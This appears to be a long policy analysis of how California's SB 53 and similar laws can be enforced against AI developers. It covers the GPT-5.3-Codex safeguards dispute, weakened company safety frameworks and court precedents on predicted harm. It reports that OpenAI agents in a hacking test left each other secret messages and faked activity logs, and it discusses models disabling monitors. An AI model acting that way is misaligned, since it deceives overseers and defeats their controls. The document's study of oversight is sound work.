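A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 only a few weeks after the law took effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI disputed the allegation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

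OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help. Among other measures, the framework then requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's wishes, with no malicious user involved. A model good at hacking could break out of OpenAI's test environments or disable the software that monitors it. Possible safeguards include a monitor that blocks harmful actions, human approval of the model's actions, and limits on its internet access.

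OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. The model met OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. It succeeded in exploiting flaws in web applications 90 percent of the time and completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI stressed that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

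The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have the misalignment safeguards in place. The system card partly supports this. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful act in progress. The company conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's explanation of why its protections are sufficient.

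OpenAI replied that its framework did not require those safeguards for this model. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

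Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him. His reading is the better one, though the text is less clear than he suggests. The framework mentions a model that can hack "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy only where it explains the risk, and the adjacent list of required safeguards has no such condition. The framework also lets OpenAI cite a model's lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report as one way to show that the risk is low, which suggests that OpenAI was supposed to write the report and make its case there. In OpenAI's favor, a separate table lists a misalignment report as the response to long-range autonomy, which fits the idea that only autonomous models need one.

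Even on OpenAI's reading, the company might have been wrong about the model. It admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card credits GPT-5.3-Codex with "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and the US government's testers saw it still finding new results after tens of hours of work. But it completed none of the long, multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes it as consistently losing track of what it was doing from one stage to the next.

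The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The OpenAI investigation Attorney General Bonta announced in the summer was about the Hugging Face attack.

### What the attorney general would have to prove

In a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, Bonta would have to prove that SB 53 covered OpenAI and the model, that the Preparedness Framework required misalignment safeguards in this situation, and that OpenAI went ahead without them. He would not need to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone had misused it. The usual civil standard of proof, more likely than not, would presumably apply.

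It would probably be easy to show that the law covers OpenAI, since the company answered the allegation by insisting that it had complied. OpenAI might argue that the duty never arose because it had only treated the model as High without finding that it was. But Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which makes that argument harder.

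Bonta would also need evidence about how OpenAI used the model internally, because the missing safeguards were for large-scale internal deployment rather than the public release, where press coverage concentrated. The framework does not define "large-scale". The system card mentions monitoring all internal use of Codex through the standard tools, which suggests wide use, but it gives no numbers, so Bonta would have to get them from the company's records.

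A judge would then have to interpret the disputed sentence, and SB 53 has no rule for choosing between two plausible readings of a company's plan. A California judge might choose the reading less favorable to the company that wrote it, as the FTC does with ambiguous claims and courts often do with contracts. But judges are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favor OpenAI.

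OpenAI might be penalized even if it acted in good faith. SB 53 excuses reasonable, honest statements about compliance, so the company could probably defend its claim that it had followed the law. There is no such excuse for failing to follow the framework itself, although an honest mistake might make the violation less severe and the fine smaller. It is also unclear whether each day of a continuing breach is a separate violation. If a judge counted the whole episode as one violation, OpenAI could be fined at most $1 million under SB 53.

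### Plans that the developer can rewrite

OpenAI could have avoided this dispute by adding a condition about autonomy to its list of safeguards before it used the model. SB 53 allows such changes. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The public may learn of a weaker safeguard weeks after the company adopted it.

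Rewriting a safety plan should not excuse a breach of the earlier version, since the company had to comply with the text that applied at the time. OpenAI wrote in February that it would make the meaning of its framework more explicit in future versions, but Not For Private Gain found that it had still not updated the framework by September.

A company can also write a plan that leaves it so much discretion that a breach is hard to imagine. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company judges whether they do. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it announces this, does not meaningfully increase the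 overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI describes its thresholds as tied to "specific operational commitments", but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's review, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The Midas Project could make a credible allegation only because the sentence about misalignment was unusually definite.

### Models that stay inside the company

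SB 53 applies to models that a developer uses only internally, but the public learns little about them. A developer must publish a transparency report only once it makes a model available to a third party, not counting outsiders who receive it mainly for testing. Until then, the state receives only confidential summaries of whatever internal assessments the company has made. In New York, a developer at least needs the new office's agreement to submit these summaries on any schedule other than every three months.

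A company's framework may also set weaker requirements for a model still in development. OpenAI requires security against theft for High models at that stage, but it promises other safeguards during development only for Critical models. Its promise about misalignment covers large-scale internal deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment.

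### Incidents below the reporting bar

OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and state officials concluded that SB 53 had not required the company to report it to them. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

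Most of the definition of a critical safety incident excludes the attack, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Those parts cover model theft, tampering or loss of control that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

But one part of the definition requires no victim. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The research group METR found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs during a test. The test measured hacking skill, so OpenAI could hardly say that it was designed to provoke deception. A reasonable official could have decided that the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic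 risk, which is a judgment about predicted danger. Snow testified before METR published its findings in late August, so the state may not have known about the faked logs.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so on Snow's reading they would not have received a report of this incident either, though they will receive reports of such incidents sooner than California does. New York's office could fix this by using its power to add reporting requirements, but California would probably need a new statute.

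Senator Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His claim is hard to check because no agency ever applied the bill, but SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

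### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require that new models be monitored for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, while developers train and evaluate them. OpenAI also asked for stricter cybersecurity throughout development.

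Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, accepted that such rules might be necessary but warned that they could protect OpenAI from competition because smaller developers would struggle to pay to comply. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025 when it opposed state rules. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, so the concern is limited for now, but it would grow if the state extended those duties to smaller companies.

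OpenAI would have lost little, because it was already doing something similar. It was preparing a more capable model, Astra, and had begun monitoring all of that model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

The proposal would still change how SB 53 works. The legislature would choose a safeguard itself, and the attorney general could act against a developer whose own plan never mentioned monitoring. Lawmakers would have to define "monitoring" carefully. In February OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex with a method it admitted could not prevent harm, and that method might satisfy a law that required only "monitoring".

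## What a breach reveals about danger, and how enforcement changes what companies promise

A developer that breaks its own safety plan may deserve a penalty even if its models are harmless, because officials and customers relied on the plan. Whether the breach also shows that the public is at risk is a separate question, though debate about AI companies often treats the two as one. Officials can fine a developer for the breach alone, but they need evidence of danger to order a model out of use.

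### Breach with and without danger

Suppose a company promised to test every model for weapons risks but skipped the tests for a small translation model. The breach would pose almost no danger, and a fine would be enough.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closer to combining breach with danger when it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025. It had committed to sharing test results but published no report with the model, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They add that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in an earlier draft of xAI's framework. That does not prove that the model was dangerous, but the company itself had once proposed those thresholds as a warning sign.

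Danger can also arise without a breach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. Some runs cost under $50. A developer breaks no promise by discovering that its model can do this. The remaining combination is a release with neither a breach nor apparent danger, in which the company runs the promised tests and the results stay far below every threshold.

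### How strong a signal a breach is

A breach can still be evidence of danger if companies with poor safeguards break their promises more often than other companies do. The evidence is stronger when that difference is larger. The numbers that follow are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 100 (10 percent) have inadequate safeguards. Of those 100, 60 (60 percent) commit a breach that outsiders can see. Of the other 900, 180 (20 percent) do. So 240 developers have a visible breach, and 60 of them, or 25 percent, have inadequate safeguards. Learning of a visible breach therefore raises the probability that a developer has inadequate safeguards from 10 to 25 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since multiplying the starting odds (1 to 9) by the ratio of the two breach rates (60 to 20, or 3) gives odds of 1 to 3.

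On these numbers, three out of four companies caught in a breach have adequate safeguards. A 25 percent chance that safeguards are inadequate is a good reason to demand documents but a weak reason, by itself, to suspend a model. A clean record is not very reassuring either, because 40 of the 100 companies with inadequate safeguards show no breach. It lowers the probability of inadequate safeguards only from 10 to about 5 percent.

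A concealed breach would be much stronger evidence of danger, because a company with good safeguards has less to hide. If 30 percent of companies with inadequate safeguards hid a breach and only 3 percent of the rest did, a hidden breach would raise the probability of inadequate safeguards to 53 percent. Repeated breaches would also be stronger evidence than a single one. Two would raise the probability to 50 percent if they were unrelated, but a company with an understaffed compliance office might miss five deadlines for one harmless reason. The subject of the promise matters too, since failing to monitor AI agents is stronger evidence of danger than failing to review a document on time.

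Outsiders see more breaches at companies that disclose more. They could check the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had described its monitoring in the model's system card, and a more secretive company might have escaped notice. A company that makes a hundred specific promises will also probably break more of them than one that makes five, and a company that makes none will have a clean record that is no evidence of safety.

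### What the studies measure

Three studies have scored companies on their safety commitments, but none estimates how often companies that break a commitment also have poor safeguards. They measure how well companies can show that they kept their commitments, how much they promised, or a mix of the two.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept eight commitments they signed in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

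A low score here does not prove a breach, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but some of them may have kept their security arrangements private. (The paper gives the average on this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-made audio and images, partly because many of them produce no audio or images.

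Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere, the lowest, 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from among the 12 would have scored 54, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what their peers already do. The researchers acknowledge that the scores are also low because the criteria are demanding. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

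Under this method, a company gets credit for having a threshold even if it set the threshold far too high, and the method cannot measure whether anyone follows the plan. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, tried to cover conduct as well in its July 2026 index. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The experts chose their own weights and had to assume that official company reports were truthful. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy more than safety.

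The two rankings differ in places. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but the institute's experts put it clearly below. A regulator who relied only on written plans could therefore misjudge which company is more careful.

### Why punishing breach discourages promises

If the law punishes only breach, the safest course for a company is to promise little. A cautious lawyer who reads "we will have outsiders test every model" would change "will" to "may". The company could keep testing as before, but nobody could sue it for stopping. Public ratings create the opposite incentive, since Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for "may" than for "will".

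Some companies have made their commitments weaker or less specific. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may notify" the authorities. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would review safety decisions, and gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The next version replaced the councils with an "appropriate governance function" and removed the figure.

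Fear of penalties does not explain all of this, because xAI made its changes before California's SB 53 became law, when no statute yet punished a company for breaking its framework. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) offers a more general explanation: vagueness preserves a company's bargaining power with regulators and rivals, while fixed triggers limit its managers' freedom when competition is intense. Legal penalties give companies another reason to avoid specific promises.

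That reason is fairly weak under SB 53, because its fines are small for a large developer. Higher fines would deter more breaches, but they would also make every specific promise riskier for the company making it. If a legislature raised the fines and still let companies decide what goes in their plans, companies might follow their plans but promise very little in them.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

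Anthropic made the most widely discussed change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. As Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" those industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

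Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trials finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later models. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

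Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

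Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding and will grade itself on. It also committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing blacked out, but Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require this.

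Critics replied that Anthropic had removed the part that mattered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was giving up hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He added that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to restore the commitment. More than three months after the revision, the institute's experts still gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, the highest grade of any company.

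Anthropic's point about competition is serious, and it says it considered quietly defining the later safeguards so loosely that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Its point about ambiguity is less convincing as a reason to drop the pause. If tests cannot show that a model is safe, caution seems more appropriate, and Anthropic had previously responded to such doubts by adding safeguards. The revision also made the policy harder to enforce. Outsiders could once ask whether Anthropic had trained a model past a threshold without the required protections, but now they must often judge whether an argument for safety is good enough.

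Anthropic did not list fear of liability among its reasons, but it now has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for legal requirements such as those of SB 53. Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's scaling policy at the time to be more comprehensive than the compliance framework. If a court decided that SB 53 binds Anthropic only to the compliance framework, the company could abandon parts of its broader policy without violating that obligation, though the law's ban on misleading statements would still apply.

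### Clauses that relax when rivals do

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. OpenAI can lower its safeguards after a rival releases a comparable model without them. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets it justify a release partly on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond that of models competitors have already released. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a Meta model might not cross it if a similar model exists elsewhere. Even before its revision, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones.

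Each clause makes sense for the company that uses it, because holding back a model gives little protection if a competitor offers the same ability. Together, these clauses can lower standards step by step. One company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second compares itself with the first and relaxes its own, and a third can then point to both. Each company adds little risk by its own estimate, but the total keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has replied that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage, according to Stelling and colleagues.

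These clauses also complicate enforcement. A developer can defend itself by pointing to a rival's carelessness, so to show a breach, an authority may have to establish what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it.

Conditions can also work in the other direction. In its new policy, Anthropic promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This avoids the ratchet, but the promise has no effect until somebody can verify what the other developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for a coordinated pause on similar conditions. The Future of Life Institute observed that none of the companies had committed to pausing first or defined what would trigger a pause.

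### Making promises harder to weaken

A legislature could set minimum content for safety frameworks, so that a company cannot protect itself by promising nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union's Code of Practice partly does this. Signatories must define risk levels by measurable abilities, including at least one level that no current model has reached. They must also cover four kinds of danger, including loss of human control. SB 53 sets no such minimums.

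The usual objection is that officials may write the wrong standards, as Anthropic argued in 2024. Judging by the scores, this seems to be more of a problem for some subjects than others. The best governance provisions from all 12 frameworks would together score 75 percent, while the median company scored 20, so good provisions exist that most companies have not adopted. Seven of the 12, for example, scored zero on internal audit, which banks have used for decades. For risk analysis, even the best provisions combined would score only 39 percent. A law could reasonably require an internal audit and a named officer responsible for risk now, and wait to set exact capability thresholds until the science improves.

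Requiring notice before a change would address a different weakness in SB 53, which lets a company weaken its plan first and explain later. If the company had to announce the change a month ahead and follow the old plan in the meantime, it could not drop a safeguard just before a release. Changes that strengthen a plan would need no delay. Notice would also help outsiders tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding, which Stelling and colleagues found difficult when companies gave no reasons. Anthropic lists marked-up comparisons for the three further versions it issued between April and May 2026, but none for the February rewrite. Notice wouldn't stop a company that is determined to drop a promise, however. Anthropic explained its February revision at length, and a month's warning would probably not have changed the outcome.

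Outside review of whether a plan is adequate would go further than the compliance audits Illinois will require, because a company would face consequences for a weak plan even if it followed that plan perfectly. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would create a federal system of evaluations.

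Such reviewers will often disagree. When two researchers on Wang's team separately answered the same yes-or-no questions about company documents, they agreed only 76 percent of the time, and judging whether a safeguard is good enough is much harder. Reviewers may also lack independence. None of the 12 companies promised in its framework to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic will choose the reviewers of its own risk reports, although it says it will avoid people with major conflicts of interest. A regulator could reduce both problems by appointing more than one reviewer and publishing their reasons.

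Mengesha proposes rewarding companies for promising more. Developers would file if-then plans in a registry run by a public authority, and those with better plans could gain lighter regulation or access to government contracts. All developers in the scheme would also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when one of their own triggers was met. The bond alone would again encourage companies to promise less, since they could protect their money by declaring few triggers. The scheme would work only if the rewards for a detailed plan outweighed the risk of losing the bond, and officials would still have to judge which plans are good.

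## How courts judge danger that has not yet caused harm

An authority that cannot point to a broken commitment must rely on predicted danger, as officials did with other technologies long before AI. Courts have upheld limits on leaded gasoline and on antibiotics in animal feed before there was firm proof that either use made people ill. They have also struck down a strict limit on a known carcinogen and lifted restrictions on naval sonar. The judges mostly agreed that the law allows action based on a prediction, but disagreed over how good the prediction must be and who must supply it.

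### When the company must prove safety

An authority's task is easiest when the company bears the burden of proof. Under American drug law, a manufacturer may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The agency must refuse approval if the company's studies fail to show that the drug is safe and effective, even if the agency has found no danger.

Congress did something similar for pesticides, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). When the government moves to suspend a pesticide already on sale, the manufacturer has to establish that it is still safe.

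The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was when tests left Anthropic unsure how serious its models' biological risks were. That doubt could keep a model off the market under drug-style approval, but would leave it on sale if the authority had to prove danger.

An approval rule also needs a test that a careful company can pass. A drug company studies one medicine, at known doses, in patients with a particular disease, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to show that the model is safe for millions of people who may ask it for anything.

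### Antibiotics in animal feed

In the European Union, an authority may need some scientific support to act early, but it does not need proof. In 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, withdrew permission to add virginiamycin to animal feed. Farmers used this antibiotic to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that related medicines would stop working in patients.

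Pfizer, which made the drug, argued that the Council had misjudged the risk and misapplied the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected all of the company's claims in September 2002, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme.

According to the case note *Precautionary principle*, the court held that officials do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real or that its effects would be serious, but they may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on conjecture that has not been scientifically verified. The court accepted the Council's decision to go against its own scientific advisers, who saw no immediate risk, because the Council had given scientific reasons for disagreeing.

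The second half of the test is essential, because without it officials could ban almost anything. Critics of the precautionary principle point out that hardly any risk can be ruled out completely. While the case was pending, a judge refused to suspend the ban. He reasoned that the transfer of resistance to humans could not be ruled out and that the consequences would be very serious, according to a press release from the EU Court of Justice. The final judgment made clear that officials also need a scientific basis for thinking that the harm could happen.

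### Lead in gasoline

American judges had faced a similar dispute in the 1970s, when about 90 percent of the country's gasoline contained lead, which refiners had added since 1923 to make engines run more efficiently. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in steps over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the rules by five votes to four.

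Nobody could isolate the effect of the lead in car exhaust. Both sides accepted that lead is poisonous in large amounts and that people absorb some of it from the air. But people also took in lead with their food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. The EPA therefore based its case on several kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive.

By one calculation, a typical man who breathed the air in parts of several large cities would absorb about 30 micrograms of lead a day from it, on top of 30 from his food. Within a year, his blood would contain 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams, which the EPA treated as a warning level. Symptoms of poisoning usually appeared at 80 or more.

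Studies of whole populations gave mixed results. Within a single metropolitan area, people who breathed more lead tended to have more of it in their blood. This pattern did not hold between cities. New Yorkers had less lead in their blood than Philadelphians even though their air contained more. The EPA discounted the comparison between cities because the researchers had not measured how much lead people ate.

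Two laboratory experiments did account for diet. In one, a man lived for 160 days in a closely monitored unit, eating food that contained traceable forms of lead and breathing air like a major city's. About 28 percent of the lead in his blood came from the air, and early results from a second subject agreed. The EPA also suggested that small children swallow street dust containing lead from exhaust. It called this a hypothesis and admitted that no single study had tested every step.

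Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, held that danger can exist even if no harm occurs. A hurricane endangers a town even if the town escapes without damage. Ethyl, one of the manufacturers, argued that harm must at least be probable. Wright disagreed, holding that danger depends on a harm's likelihood and severity, so a small chance of a grave harm may justify action just as a large chance of a lesser harm does.

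Wright relied on a case about a mining company that dumped waste containing asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. Only an unproved medical theory linked swallowing the fibers to cancer. Another appeals court had still ordered the dumping to end, but it gave the company a reasonable time to comply because the risk was uncertain. The EPA had likewise chosen to phase lead down rather than ban it. Judges may accept weaker evidence for a mild remedy than for a drastic one.

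Under the ruling, the EPA could draw conclusions from incomplete data if it explained them rationally, but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". Wright also warned against pushing the trade-off between likelihood and severity too far, citing a case in which the worst kind of nuclear accident was so improbable that regulators had needed to give it only minimal attention. The judges did not decide which side had the better science. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and Wright conceded that the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

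Judge Malcolm Wilkey, joined by two colleagues, called the majority's approach "the plainest license for the wildest speculation". He wrote that all true risk assessment rests on facts. He argued that the best evidence of future harm from exhaust would be past harm, and that 50 years of leaded gasoline had produced no clear proof of any. He also saw gaps in the EPA's account of how lead got from the fuel tank to the bloodstream. He added that every other federal department that commented on the agency's first two scientific reports had criticized them.

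Wilkey's demand for evidence of past harm makes some sense for a product that people have used for decades, but for a new product it would mean waiting for the first victims. Wright replied that an unprecedented threat has, by definition, no earlier disasters to cite. Wilkey's complaint about missing links is harder to dismiss, because a dangerous substance or ability harms nobody unless something connects it to a victim.

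Wright gave great weight to the EPA's own reading of "endanger". That part of the ruling is dated, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* requires federal judges to interpret such words for themselves.

### Benzene in workplaces

The Supreme Court set a higher standard in 1980, under a different statute. The case concerned benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. Employers had to keep benzene below 10 parts per million in workplace air. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit to 1 part per million, which it expected to cost industry $266 million in equipment alone.

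OSHA had little evidence that benzene harmed workers at the old limit. It applied a general policy that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise, so the limit should be as low as companies could manage. It said it could not draw a dose-response curve, a graph showing how much illness each level of exposure causes. One study, by Dow Chemical, found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers with low exposure, when 0.2 would be expected by chance. But all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals.

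The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, meaning that not all the justices who voted with him shared his reasons. He held that OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers at significant risk. In his view, "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving unsafe even though it sometimes kills people.

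Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling gasoline vapors with 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. He left the wide range between those odds to the agency's judgment.

OSHA had to show that a significant risk was at least "more likely than not" to exist, but it did not have to show that harm itself was more likely than not. Suppose the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that workers face at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. If the agency reasonably considers that chance significant, it has met the standard, even though any given worker will almost certainly survive.

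Stevens denied that this would leave OSHA helpless when the science was uncertain. The agency did not have to calculate an exact probability or come close to scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and could err on the side of protecting workers too much. It could also set a moderate limit, require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below that limit, and lower it if the results showed it was too high.

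OSHA might have won the case by arguing that even the risk its opponents estimated was too high to tolerate. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is a risk of about one in 2,000 per worker, half the level that Stevens said a reasonable person might consider significant. OSHA rejected the estimate, partly because it believed it had to choose the most protective limit regardless of the size of the risk.

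Justice Thurgood Marshall feared in dissent that an agency with poor data would have to wait for deaths or "deceive the public" with a meaningless finding. Later events partly support him. By 1986 nobody disputed that benzene posed significant health risks, according to the D.C. Circuit's *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*. Yet OSHA readopted the limit of 1 part per million only in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

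The test can also result in no new limit. According to the Justice Department, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in cotton textile mills. The Secretary of Labor still found too little evidence that lower limits would reduce a significant risk.

### Stopping something before trial

Anyone who wants a preliminary injunction, a court order restraining conduct before a trial, usually needs stronger evidence of harm. The leading case concerns sonar that the US Navy used in training off southern California. Environmental groups argued that the sonar injured whales and other marine mammals, and that the Navy should have written a full environmental impact statement first. The Navy replied that nobody had documented such an injury there in 40 years. The groups answered that deep-diving whales could suffer injuries that nobody would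 see.

The lower courts thought the groups had a strong legal case and had shown a "possibility" of irreparable harm. They let the exercises continue but imposed restrictions, such as requiring the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and removed the restrictions the Navy had challenged. A plaintiff seeking an order must show that it will probably win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor granting it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and would have let a plaintiff with a very strong legal case obtain an order on a lower likelihood of harm.

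The majority thought realistic training against enemy submarines plainly mattered more than the injuries, so it did not need to decide how likely they were. It was more receptive to the Navy's own predictions. An appeals court had called the Navy's fears for its training speculative, and the justices answered that the harm an injunction might do is almost always speculative. They deferred to senior officers' forecasts and said the Navy need not wait to challenge the injunction until it could no longer train enough sailors, because by then it might be too late. Officials who want to stop an AI model would make much the same argument about waiting, but a developer that supplies the military could use the ruling against them.

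The ruling also bears on how courts remedy a breach. The groups claimed that the Navy had failed to prepare a legally required document. The Court saw no basis for stopping the sonar until the document was ready, since a judge could order the Navy to write it. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a promised test should expect an order to run the test rather than to withdraw the model.

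### One model under five standards

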